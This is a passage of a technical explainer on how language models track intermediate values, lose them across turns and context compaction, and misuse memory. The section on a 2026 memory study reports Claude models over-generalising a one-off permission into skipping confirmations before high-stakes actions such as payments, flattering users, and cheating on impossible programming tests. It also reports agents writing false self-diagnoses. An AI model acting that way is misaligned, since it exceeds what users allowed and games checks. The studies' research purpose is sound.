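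Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, made errors like this on purpose. They trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, to write out long multiplications, then changed one number in its working and let it continue. In 8,493 × 7, they changed a carry from 2 to 4, and the model then wrote 59,471 instead of 59,451, as the altered carry implies. In other cases the change had no effect on the result. When one factor was 1, for example, the model copied the other number straight from the question without using the altered carry. Such shortcuts were the most common reason that a change had no effect.

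The words around the numbers mattered much less. When Zhu and colleagues trained the model on working that contained only numbers and symbols, it did as well as before or slightly better. That probably holds only for a model that has learned one fixed procedure. A general-purpose model also has to choose which procedure to use, and it may need words for that.

Researchers found a limit to how much work a model can do between two written values. In one version of a grid puzzle, the model stored each intermediate number as a single vector. The researchers then merged neighbouring steps, so that the model had to do up to three comparisons and additions at once. It still handled values of one or two digits, but its accuracy on larger ones fell almost to zero. A model that leaves out written steps to save space can fail in the same way.

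### What makes a written value usable

A stock record might read "40 to start, 12 sold, 30 delivered, 7 sold, 2 returned." These entries imply a current stock of 53, but the record doesn't include that number. Any later step that needs it has to redo the whole calculation, possibly within one forward pass. If the model writes "stock now: 53", the later step only has to look it up.

Experiments with the n-back task show how much writing intermediate results can matter. Letters appear one at a time, and for each one the model or person says whether it matches the letter two places earlier. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the task to 54 open-weight models and kept all the earlier letters, numbered, in the context. The models still reported a match for 33% of ordinary letters that didn't match, compared with 7% for people. The letter two places back changes at each turn,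 and most of the models had to work out which one it was without writing anything. Only three of the 54 reasoned before answering, and they were the only ones to beat people at telling real matches from lures, which are letters that match something at the wrong distance.

Restating a value just before the step that uses it also helps. After a correction, the text contains both 2,767 and 2,776, and the model may read the wrong one. A line giving both partial products immediately before the addition shows which value is current. The evidence that nearness itself helps is mostly indirect and comes from the long-context experiments described below.

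The form of an intermediate result matters because the model reads tokens, and a long number may be split into several tokens at odd places. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used short English words and two-digit numbers in its tests to minimize errors from such splits. Giving every value a label and a unit in a consistent layout seems sensible for a similar reason, though none of these experiments tested it.

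### Tests borrowed from psychology

Psychologists distinguish between holding information and doing something with it. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested both in open-weight models. The six ordinary models repeated 50 digits in order almost perfectly, while people typically manage about seven. When asked to repeat 15 digits backwards, the same models scored from 0% to 83%. People typically manage five backwards, so the best models were still well ahead, but reversing the list removed much of their advantage.

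Adding reasoning gave mixed results. It helped some weaker models recall digits in reverse order, but it didn't help on a test of remembering words while judging sentences. It helped most on the flanker task, where the correct response depends on the middle letter of a row and the surrounding letters may point to a different response. When the surrounding letters conflicted with the middle one, Llama 3.1 8B was right 47% of the time, and a reasoning version of it was right 91% of the time.

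Reasoning was least useful in card sorting, where the player has to infer a sorting rule from feedback and the rule later changes without warning. Healthy adults get about 77% right. The reasoning version of Llama scored between 14% and 30%, depending on the instructions, and the ordinary version between 28% and 33%. Qwen3-8B reached 53% at best. Its reasoning often ran past the 30,000-token limit, and the reasoning models' traces included cards they had never been shown.

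These were small or fairly old models, and the Qwen comparison was between different generations, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current systems. The contrast between the tests is still informative because the flanker task puts everything the model needs in one short row, while card sorting requires it to keep track of the current rule over about a hundred turns. The reasoning models did badly at card sorting even though all the feedback was in the context.

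### How errors accumulate

If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and never corrects itself, it completes $t$ steps without a mistake with probability $p^t$. At 99% per step, 100 steps succeed 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the time, or about 37%. Sinha and colleagues turn the formula around to get the number of steps $H_s$ at which success falls to a chosen rate $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

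| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Going from 99% to 99.9% hardly shows on a test of single steps, but it allows a chain ten times as long.

Accuracy can fall as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of many words, each paired with a number. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total without reasoning first. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

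They then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Even very large models, which were almost perfect with a clean history, got worse when it contained errors. A model trained to continue text tends to continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because of their training, or because the software had removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they worked out each turn afresh.

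Reasoning also let models take many more steps in a single turn. Without it, even large models couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers. In September 2025, using reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432 numbers and GPT-5 could add 2,176, each getting the right total at least 80% of the time. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,750 steps. Numbers can be added in any order, however, so models might manage fewer steps on a task where each step depends on the previous one.

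*Law And Order* (2026) found a similar pattern in translating tax law into formal rules, with errors concentrated in the examples that had longer chains of calculation. Longer examples may also be harder in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the length.

What becomes of an error depends on the steps that follow it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, write this as

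$$e_{t+1} = J_t e_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $e_t$ is the error so far, $J_t$ is the factor by which the next step enlarges or shrinks it, and $\varepsilon_t$ is any new error. They offer it as a way of thinking and not as a measurement, but it fits the multiplication well. Adding the other product leaves the error at 9. If the next step multiplies the total by 12, the error grows to 108. If the next step rounds to the nearest thousand, both 23,596 and 23,587 become 24,000 and the error disappears. It makes sense to check a value most carefully just before a step that will magnify any mistake in it.

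### What rechecking changes

Suppose a check after each step repairs four out of five wrong values. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an error rises from 37% to 82%. But a check can also replace a right value with a wrong one. If that happens to one right value in 200, the chance drops to about 50%, and at one in 124 the check no longer helps.

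A check that starts from the suspect value can only confirm the steps after it. Repeating the addition with 2,767, for example, gives 23,587 again. Casting out nines, a test that compares remainders after division by nine, also misses the mistake, because swapping two digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine. Checking the last digit does catch it, since 7 × 8 ends in 6 and 23,587 ends in 7. Recalculating 347 × 8 from the question also catches it.

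*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out long tasks, reports that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback, and can make it worse. In one comparison it describes, GPT-3.5 was right 66% of the time and corrected 27% of its errors. The strongest model was right 94% of the time but corrected only 17% of its errors, perhaps because its few mistakes were hard ones.

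*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary models and found that both reached 96–99% accuracy when their working contained no detectable failure. On tasks that reward step-by-step calculation, reasoning models recovered from a failure two to three times as often as ordinary models. Among traces with a failure, the recovery rate was 39 percentage points higher in those that contained self-correction. This is a correlation, and the failures that models detect may simply be easier to fix.

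When a model doesn't recover from a mistake, it often builds on it. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examined 484 wrong answers to maths problems. In 89% of them, the model had made an early error, then kept to it and justified it. The share was 93% for the smallest model and 80% for gpt-oss-120b. Since the sample contained only wrong answers, it doesn't show how often models recover from an early error. The paper proposes deleting the text from the mistake onwards and restarting from there, because asking the model to continue leaves the mistake in its context.

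### How long to reason

Some products let the user choose how much a model reasons, as with the low, medium and high settings of gpt-oss. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, finds that accuracy typically rises as reasoning gets longer, then peaks and falls. It also finds that models tend to write too much on easy problems, which researchers call overthinking, and too little on hard ones.

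Marjanović and colleagues measured how DeepSeek-R1's accuracy varies with the length of its reasoning. The model attempted each of 30 problems from the AIME, a math contest, 50 times. On many problems, accuracy was highest for attempts of medium length. They also tested multiplication. For numbers of up to six digits, R1 was always right, however long it reasoned. Above 12 digits, it almost always failed. Between 7 and 11 digits, accuracy rose with length and then dropped sharply. Qwen3 and gpt-oss showed the same rise and fall on the AIME problems.

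This doesn't prove that the extra text caused the failures. R1 determined the length of each attempt, and an attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that in some long attempts R1 never found a workable approach, while in others it found the right answer and then rejected it. Stopping earlier would have helped only in the second case.

Their experiment with forced limits is better evidence of how many tokens R1 needs, because the researchers set the length of its reasoning. Without a limit, R1 wrote an average of 1,388 tokens on the GSM8K maths problems. The researchers cut its reasoning off at various points and made it answer immediately. R1 lost little accuracy when it used about half the tokens.

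Asking R1 in the prompt to limit its reasoning didn't work. With budgets from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, it wrote about 8,000 tokens each time, and raising the budget from 2,000 to 32,000 lengthened its reasoning by only 5%. Its training had rewarded correct answers and proper format, but not keeping to a budget. When the researchers trained a small model with a reward for staying close to the requested length, it learned to do so, but it solved fewer problems than a model trained without that reward. An effort setting that the developer has trained into a model is therefore likely to work better than a sentence in the prompt. Users can choose a level by trying several on problems with known answers.

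### Recall and reasoning as the context fills

A model may accept a very long text and still use parts of it poorly.

To test simple recall, Marjanović and colleagues placed an invented fact in the first half of a text of 120,000 tokens and asked R1 about it. R1 answered correctly in 95 of 100 cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model without reasoning, answered correctly in all 100. In some of its failures, R1 began to write unrelated text in Chinese instead of answering.

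They also tested whether R1 could recall something from its own reasoning by asking it to state a historical fact, solve ten AIME problems, and then repeat the fact. In 15 of 50 attempts, R1 never stated a fact at the start. In the other 35, it repeated the fact correctly about 30 times, or nearly 85%. This sample is too small to show whether R1 recalls its own text less well than text in a prompt.

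One possible reason for such losses is that attention weights sum to one, so each added token competes for a share. If the relevant token's match score is 10 points above all the others, it gets

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + n - 1}$$

of the weight in a text of $n$ tokens. That is 96% at 1,000 tokens and 18% at 100,000. Trained models can counter this with sharper scores or by using several layers, so the calculation illustrates the problem and doesn't predict how large it will be. Nor is it the whole explanation. Du and colleagues found in 2025 that long inputs can lower performance even when the model retrieves the relevant facts perfectly, and even when the experimenters restrict attention to the relevant tokens.

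Irrelevant text can also change how much a model reasons. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models 400 olympiad-level maths problems, once alone and once after a long passage from Shakespeare's plays.

| Model | Correct, problem alone | Correct, after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
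| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

All five models reasoned less and solved fewer problems. The researchers ran two of the models 50 times on each of 30 of the problems and found that most of the loss was on the medium and hard ones. A few hundred irrelevant tokens were enough to shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on an easier set of problems.

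Most of the missing text was checking. In Qwen3-32B, the reasoning before the first candidate answer shrank by 12% and the reasoning after it by 36%. Rodionov and colleagues then took reasoning that was almost finished, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model rewrite them. The model ended its reasoning there 21% of the time when the context held only the problem, and 46% of the time when 16,000 irrelevant tokens came first. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the extra text had made the model more likely to stop.

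Shorter reasoning isn't always worse. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's reasoning shrank the most, by 74%, when it answered a science question after an unrelated one, but its accuracy fell by less than a point. On the same science questions, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell by 21 points after the Shakespeare passage. Irrelevant text doesn't always shorten reasoning either. When Marjanović and colleagues asked R1 factual questions and gave it a passage that didn't contain the answer, it wrote about 1,300 tokens on average, compared with 200 when the passage was correct. A model can dismiss the Shakespeare passage in one sentence, but it takes longer to rule out a passage presented as the source of the answer.

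### Finding the failure in a transcript

The easiest way to find a dropped value is to trace each number a step uses back to the line where the model last wrote it. In the multiplication, a model might write 20,820 and then add 2,776 + 2,082, losing a zero. Zhu and colleagues call this a copy error and distinguish it from an addition error, where the model adds the right numbers but gets the wrong sum. A model can also leave out a value entirely, such as when it includes only four of five listed expenses in a total. Nothing in the text marks the omission, so the reader has to count the values.

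Marjanović and colleagues show R1 repeating derivations as it works out how many ways eight people can sit around a table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas sit together. It soon reaches the correct answer, 720, but then tries another method and gets 240. Several cycles later it repeats that calculation and gets 240 again, and later still it gets 480. They measure such repetition by the share of five-word sequences that recur. This share was higher on harder problems, and there was some sign that it was higher in wrong answers. A second derivation is useful if it takes a different route, since repeating the same one only makes the text longer.

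The table problem also contains a contradiction, since 720 and 240 can't both be right. R1's transcript includes the question of which is correct, but a conflict like this is resolved only when the transcript explains why one figure is wrong. The 240 counts only the seatings with Pierre in the middle of the three. Putting him at either end gives another 240 each, which makes 720. Undetected conflicts are more dangerous, such as a budget given as £4,000 on one page and £4,500 ten pages later, so it is worth searching a long transcript for every mention of an important quantity.

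The traces in which Rodionov and colleagues found missing checks looked normal. They contained only brief remarks that the extra text was irrelevant, followed by ordinary reasoning. To detect the missing checks, users have to ask the same question in a new conversation and compare the answers, along with the number of reasoning tokens if the product reports it. When a product hides the reasoning, users have to find the other failures this way too.

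If a reader finds a faulty line and asks the model to "double-check", that line stays in the context. Sinha and colleagues found that telling models to verify their answers only partly offset the effect of earlier mistakes, and that removing the old turns helped more. Starting a new conversation with the question and the values already verified removes both the mistake and the clutter, if whoever starts it copies over everything the remaining steps need.

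## Carrying results across turns and past a full context window

Copying verified values into a new conversation means choosing what the model will be able to read. Product software makes the same choice, usually out of sight, at two moments. When a turn ends, it may drop the chain of thought and keep only the answer. When the context window fills up, it has to remove or shorten something to make room. (Recall can also get worse inside a window that still has space, but then the text is at least there to find.)

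A turn runs from the user's message to the model's finished answer, including any tool calls. Suppose a user asks a model to compare quotes from four suppliers. The model works out four delivered prices in its reasoning, but its answer names only the cheapest supplier. The user then asks how much more the second cheapest would cost. If the reasoning is still in the context, the model can subtract one price from the other. Otherwise it has to work out the prices again and may get a different result. A number that the model secretly picked for a guessing game is harder to recover, because nothing in the visible conversation determines it.

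A user can avoid losing the prices by asking for all four in the answer, since products normally keep answers in the context window while there is room.

### What each developer keeps of earlier reasoning

Early reasoning models began each turn without their previous reasoning. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes this rule for o3 and o4-mini, and in October 2025 Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* described it for Claude. Both companies have since changed the default for newer models. Google attaches an encrypted "thought signature" to many of Gemini's responses and, in *Thought signatures*, asks developers to send it back with the next request.

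The table gives the rules for each company's API, the programming interface that developers use, and what the documentation adds about chat apps.

| Product | Reasoning from earlier turns | Reasoning between tool calls in one turn | Documentation as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, models before GPT-5.6 | The API leaves it out by default | Stays if the developer sends it back | 22 November 2026 |
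| OpenAI API, GPT-5.6 models | Stays by default, if the request includes or links to the earlier responses | Stays if the developer sends it back | 22 November 2026 |
| Anthropic API, Opus from 4.5, Sonnet from 4.6, Haiku 5.5, Fable and Mythos | Stays by default, if the developer sends it back | Stays, and the developer must send it back | 25 November 2026 |
| Anthropic API, older models | The API removes it | Stays, and the developer must send it back | 25 November 2026 |
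| Google API, Gemini 3 | Google recommends sending signatures back but accepts requests without them | The request fails without the signatures | 29 August 2026 |
| claude.ai | The app may drop the oldest text first | No separate rule | 22 October 2026 |
| ChatGPT and the Gemini app | Outside the scope of the API rules | Outside the scope of the API rules | 22 November and 29 August 2026 |

GPT-6 also supports reusing reasoning across turns, according to OpenAI. Developers can check each response to see whether the model could use reasoning from all turns or only from the current one. The cloud platform version of Google's *Thought signatures* is worded more strictly and says developers must return earlier signatures to keep the full context. The claude.ai entry comes from a footnote in Anthropic's *Context windows*. A chat app is separate software built around a model, and its maker can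 keep more or less than the API does by default, so an API rule doesn't establish how the app handles the same model.

All three companies preserve reasoning during tool calls, because a tool result arrives in the middle of an unfinished answer. In Google's example, a user asks Gemini to check a flight and, if it is late, book a taxi for two hours before departure. The model requests the flight status, receives a new departure time of noon, and books a taxi for 10 a.m. Without its earlier reasoning, it would have to reconstruct the plan before booking the taxi.

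### Sending the reasoning back

Returning the encrypted reasoning prevents loss between turns most completely, because the model gets back the exact text it wrote. OpenAI says this improves quality over several turns and makes better use of stored computation.

Keeping old reasoning takes up space in the context window and costs money. If a model writes 8,000 tokens of reasoning per turn, the request for turn 21 contains 160,000 tokens of old reasoning. Over the 21 turns, the model writes 168,000 tokens of reasoning and rereads 1.68 million tokens of old reasoning. Prompt caching, in which the provider stores its computation for text that later requests repeat, lowers the charge for rereading but doesn't free any room in the window. Anthropic states that keeping old reasoning never harms performance, but it also warns, on its page about context windows, that accuracy and recall decline as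 the token count grows. Both statements could be true of typical conversations, but developers whose conversations are very long should probably test the effect.

The developer also has to leave the earlier conversation unchanged. Many programs rewrite the system message for every request, for example to insert the current time. On Anthropic's newest models, such a change invalidates all the reasoning that follows it. According to Anthropic's migration guide, the API then either rejects the request or drops the reasoning, depending on a setting. The check stops people from replaying reasoning under instructions that the model didn't have when it produced that reasoning. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI also removes reasoning when someone has edited the text before it, and the response can include the reason. Deleting an earlier message invalidates later reasoning at Anthropic, but deleting a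 whole item doesn't do so by itself at OpenAI. With either company, it is safest to add new information at the end and leave the rest unchanged.

Switching models can also discard earlier reasoning. On Anthropic's own API, a conversation keeps its reasoning when it moves from Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.1 but loses it when it moves the other way. OpenAI drops reasoning when a conversation moves to another model family or to a less capable model in the same family. A product that switches to a cheaper model partway through a conversation may therefore lose the earlier reasoning even though every message remains on the screen.

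### Clearing tool results and compacting the conversation

Keeping reasoning from earlier turns fills the window sooner. Most current Claude models have a window of one million tokens, and older ones have 200,000. If the input alone is too long, Anthropic's API rejects the request. If the window fills while a recent model is writing, the response stops there. An app that drops the oldest text first avoids the rejection, but that text often includes the user's original instructions.

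A simple way to make room is to delete old tool results. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task by calling tools, may read dozens of files and need only a line or two from each. Anthropic offers a setting that removes old results or old reasoning by a fixed rule. Because the server removes them, the remaining reasoning isn't invalidated, as it would be by a developer's own edits. The model can no longer reread what the server removed, though it can often call the tool again. A second call can recover a file that hasn't changed but not a share price at 9 a.m., so the model should write down values that may change before they are cleared.

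Compaction replaces a long context with a shorter summary. Anthropic recommends that developers who do this themselves summarise everything in one message, then start the next request with that summary and the new instruction, without any earlier turns or reasoning. The company says it trains Claude on long tasks in this form and that this method performs about as well as more elaborate schemes for most workloads, but gives no figures. It also advises against compacting while the model is waiting for a tool result. Developers can instead have Anthropic's servers compact the context and supply their own instructions for the summary, such as to preserve every position size and stated assumption. OpenAI's *Compact a response* documents a similar service, and OpenAI can also compact automatically during a conversation.

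### A 200,000-token window under repeated compaction

The sizes in this example are assumptions, and real products will differ. The system message and tool descriptions take 15,000 tokens. Another 25,000 stay free for reasoning and output, the reserve OpenAI suggests to beginners. That leaves 160,000 tokens for the work. Each step adds 4,000 tokens of reasoning, tool calls and results, so the space runs out after 40 steps. The software then writes an 8,000-token summary, which leaves 152,000 tokens, enough for 38 more steps. Each later compaction condenses the old summary and the latest steps into a new summary of the same size.

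| Compaction | After step | Text produced so far | Summary tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 160,000 | 200 |
| 2 | 78 | 312,000 | 103 |
| 3 | 116 | 464,000 | 69 |
| 4 | 154 | 616,000 | 52 |
| 5 | 192 | 768,000 | 42 |

The task can go on indefinitely, but by the fifth compaction the summary has room for only about 42 tokens per step, or roughly one long sentence. In practice it will describe recent steps at more length and early ones hardly at all. A detail from step 10 has to survive every compaction, because later summaries can't recover what an earlier one left out. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each time, its chance of surviving all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

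The software could keep each summary and add the next one after it. Nothing would then be rewritten more than once, but the summaries would gradually fill the window. The stretches of work would shrink from 40 steps to 38, 36 and so on, and the job would have to stop after 420 steps.

A million-token window would hold all 192 steps without compaction, but at a higher cost. If each step is one request, the model would read about 76 million tokens in total. With compaction, it reads about 19 million, including the text it reads to write the summaries. Caching reduces the charge in both cases, although the provider has to restart the cache after each compaction.

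### Training a model to carry over a short state

Software outside the model usually triggers compaction when the context window gets too full. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues built something similar into the reasoning itself in *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), using a training method called Delethink. The model reasons in chunks of about 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, the software clears the context and starts the next one with the original question and roughly the last 4,000 tokens of reasoning. Reinforcement learning rewards the final answer, so the model gradually learns to put the information it will need later near the end of each chunk.

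A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way could reason for 24,000 tokens in total, and it matched or beat a model trained in the ordinary way, with all 24,000 tokens in view. Chunking saves more computation as the reasoning gets longer, because attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones in view. A chain of 96,000 tokens needs about 4.6 billion comparisons per layer with the ordinary method and about 740 million in chunks, including those for rereading the carried text. Training also involves computation other than attention, so the estimated saving in training time is smaller. For reasoning of that length, the researchers estimated that training would take one H100 processor 27 months with the ordinary method and 7 with theirs.

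The method suits tasks whose current state is short, such as tracking the five cups. An audit in which any of 600 entries may matter later would be harder to fit into 4,000 tokens, and the model could not recover an entry it dropped at a chunk boundary.

### Notes files and saved facts

An agent can also write to a file outside its context and read it later. Compaction doesn't change the file, so a figure the agent copied there at step 10 is still exact at step 192. But the model has to recognise in time that the figure will matter, and something has to bring the file back into the context. It helps if the model knows how much room is left in its context. After each tool call, Anthropic's API gives some models, including Claude Sonnet 5, the number of tokens remaining, but recent Opus and Fable models get this only if the developer sets a budget.

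Assistants with a memory feature apply the same idea to facts about the user. A component stores selected statements from a conversation, and the software copies some into later conversations. Each copied statement takes up space in the context window and can become outdated. Assistants' own descriptions of these features are often unreliable, so it is better to read the stored text where the product displays it.

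Except for returning the original reasoning, all these methods select or rewrite the text before the model processes it again. Four studies from 2026 examined the problems this can cause.

### A total without the sums behind it

Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, planted errors in small problems and tested whether a model could correct them from its notes. In one problem, someone buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, which comes to $46. The experiment leads the model to believe that the pens cost $27 in total, so it concludes that the whole purchase costs $55. After several more turns that build on this error, the software condenses the conversation into a short note. A new session then receives the note and a correction that points to the error without giving the right answer.

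If the note kept the $55 and dropped the prices, no model of any size recovered the right total, because it can't be calculated without the prices. Four of the eight models confidently repeated the wrong total, although they would have declined to answer with an empty note. The OpenAI and Anthropic models declined in both cases. When these models had to fill in a form with no option to decline, they entered the wrong total 72% to 100% of the time.

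Kwon compares this with 0% for an empty note, but an empty note doesn't contain the old figure, so the model could hardly have entered it. It might have entered another wrong figure. The four models that answered when they should have declined are better evidence that a lossy memory is worse than none. That claim applies only when the stored conclusion is wrong. A note with the correct total but no prices is useful until someone questions the total.

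A note of the same length that kept the prices and dropped the total mostly solved the problem. Adding meaningless text to the poor note didn't help, so the improvement came from the content. When a model wrote the notes under a one-line instruction to keep the source, later sessions recovered the right answer 49% to 88% of the time if the writer was a weak model and every time if it was a strong one. The fix fails when the source is too long for the note, and the failure goes unnoticed unless the note records whether it is complete. Kwon worked alone and built most of the notes from templates, but found the same pattern with three existing memory systems and with a standard test of customer-service agents.

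A user can check a summary by pasting it into a new conversation and asking how the result would change if one input were different. For the stationery, the user could ask what the total would be if pens cost $1. If the summary includes the prices, the model can calculate the new total of $37. If the model can't give a new total, or repeats $55, the summary has left out the working.

### Hearsay that hardens into fact

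A summary can also lose the doubt in a statement. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested this with remarks that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator. The memory products mem0 and LangMem rewrote every such remark as fact, while a simple store that saved each message word for word never did.

Kwon then had five models grant or refuse access to files. When a note stated that Alice, who was only a viewer, had "admin" clearance, all five wrongly granted 81% of the requests, essentially every one that an administrator could have made. Claiming that the note came from an official system made no difference, but changing its wording did. When the note said that Alice was "probably" an administrator, the two Claude models granted no improper requests, and the other three wrongly granted 24% to 40%. But most models treated "reportedly" like a plain statement.

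A true fact that has gone out of date can cause the same failure as a planted false remark. In some sessions, Alice really had been an administrator but later lost the role. When the same conversation mentioned the change, both products updated their records and the agent granted no improper requests. When the change happened elsewhere, the old fact stayed in the store with no sign of its age, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. These figures come from 16 requests per product in artificial scenarios, so they illustrate how the failure happens but are weak evidence of how often it causes harm.

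Labelling the fact "unverified" helped only partly. Telling the agent to distrust the memory stopped the improper grants, but the agent then referred every request to a person, even when the memory was right. Word-for-word storage with the label cut the improper grants to 6% or less on four models but left the fifth, Qwen-2.5-72B, at 72%. Giving the agent a staff directory as a second source worked best. The three models in that test refused all the improper requests and granted the legitimate ones, but the directory was always correct, which a real one may not be.

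A user can test whether an assistant's saved memories preserve uncertainty by telling it something tentative, such as "I might move to Leeds in the spring", and then opening the list of memories. If the entry is "The user is moving to Leeds", the product has dropped the uncertainty. Anything with serious consequences needs to be checked against a second source. It also helps to tell the assistant explicitly when a fact changes, because it may have no other way to detect the change.

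### Agents that misdiagnose their own failures

In those experiments the original remark was at least accurate as a report, but an agent can also store something that was false from the start. In the Reflexion method, an agent that fails at a task writes a short explanation of what went wrong and reads it before the next attempt. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined old logs of GPT-3.5 doing this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores.

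The agent needed at least one such reflection on 50 tasks. On 16 of them, at least half of the reflections after the first nearly copied an earlier one. None of the 121 reflections on those 16 tasks mentioned the right object. One task was to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the simulation restated the task before every attempt.

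A count of 0 in 121 is so extreme that it may partly reflect a mismatch between tasks and reflections in the old logs. GPT-4o-mini named the right object every time on the same 16 tasks. How much damage the false reflections did is also uncertain. When Dixit and colleagues removed the memory, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on the first attempt, whereas those two had taken seven and eight attempts with the memory. It failed the other 14 either way. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the original runs, reporting an average of 7.6 attempts to solve these tasks in one place and no solution within ten attempts in another. The safest reading is that bad reflections can hold an agent back on some tasks it could otherwise do.

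The researchers then replaced the agent's own diagnosis with facts from the log. A small program listed the actions that had no effect or that the agent had repeated. The agent now named the right object in 86% of its reflections, though the new prompt also restated the task, which would help by itself. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, so a correct diagnosis wasn't enough where the model lacked the ability to do them.

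Someone who runs an agent can compare its notes after two or three failures. If the notes are nearly the same, or don't name what the task is about, the next attempt should start without them. That attempt should include the original request and the exact error message instead of the agent's explanation.

### Permission that spreads to other tasks

Even an accurate note can cause harm when a model applies it to a different situation. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had Claude models do 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the model asked for confirmation, the user told it to go ahead without checking. The model then wrote a note for future sessions. In a later session with the note loaded, it faced one of 300 simulated situations with much higher stakes, where a check would have revealed a problem. In one simulation, it sent $1.2 million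 in payments to an unverified account.

| | No memory | With the model's own note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, acts without the necessary check | under 1% | 66–81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, acts without the necessary check | under 1% | 35–58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prefers the user's weaker poem | 21% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, finds flaws in sound arguments | about 1% | about 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, cheats on impossible programming tests | 29% | 74% |

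The other rows follow the same design with different notes. In the poem row, users had asked for kindness after a painful event, and in the arguments row, users had suffered because someone failed to point out their mistakes. Before the programming tests, the models had correctly updated some outdated tests. The notes about this hardly affected Claude Fable 5 but strongly affected Opus 4.8, so a stronger model isn't necessarily more vulnerable.

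Part of the problem arises when the model writes the note. The user said "No need to check with me" about one clean-up, but in the autonomy experiment 69% to 94% of the notes, depending on the model, stated a standing rule. The rest arises when the model reads the note. When Liang and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 the full transcript of the chore instead, the rate of unsafe actions still rose to between 10% and 60%, even though the transcript showed exactly what the user had allowed. The rate was usually lower than with a note, but it could be just as high on tasks with a batch of items to process.

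The researchers chose situations where the old permission clearly didn't apply, and they loaded the memory every time. A product that retrieves notes only when they seem relevant might make fewer mistakes. The rates therefore don't predict how often an assistant will make such mistakes in daily use.

A user can start by reading the saved notes and adding any missing limit, such as "only for the clean-up on 3 March". But ratings of how broad a note was didn't reliably predict what the model did with it, so a better check is to give the assistant the same request twice, once with memory on and once with it off. The request should be one where the right response is known, such as an argument with an obvious flaw or a harmless deletion that the assistant ought to confirm first. If the response is worse with memory on, the user should delete the note that caused the change. For payments and other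 irreversible actions, the software should require confirmation regardless of what the notes contain.

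## Keeping a hidden choice fixed during a conversation

A model can usually preserve a result by writing it in its answer, but not when a user asks it to think of a word and keep it secret. In Hangman, for example, the host picks a word, shows a blank for each letter, and fills in the letters that the player guesses. A human host can remember the word, but for a language model, it has to be in text that the model can read and the player can't.

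The chain of thought can hold a hidden choice, such as a secret word, if the product keeps the reasoning between turns, which depends on the developer and the model. If the product drops it, the model may choose one word in its reasoning and a different one a turn later. In November 2025, a summary of Gemini 3's reasoning showed it choosing "galaxy" on the first turn and working from "jungle" on the second. A model that replies without reasoning may never have picked a word.

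The same problem arises in more serious uses. A simulated patient for medical students must have the same illness for the whole interview, and a simulated seller must keep the same minimum price. If the illness changes halfway through, a student who reasons well from the early answers may still get the diagnosis wrong.

### Asking about every number

A simple test, which researchers published in 2025 and revised in January 2026, asks a model to think of a number, for example from 1 to 10. Once the model has replied that it has one, the software copies the conversation and asks a different question in each copy. One copy asks whether the number is 1, another whether it is 2, and so on, with many repetitions. Suppose the model picks number $i$ with probability $q_i$ and then answers truthfully. It says yes to $i$ exactly that often, so

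$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes to } i) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} q_i = 1$$

The total should be 1 even if the model strongly favours some numbers. A model that always picked seven, for example, would get a total of exactly 1. A total below 1 means the model denies numbers too often, and a total above 1 means it confirms too many. The 17 models in the study generally failed this test. Their answers also leaned towards seven, as people's do, but that bias isn't a failure in itself.

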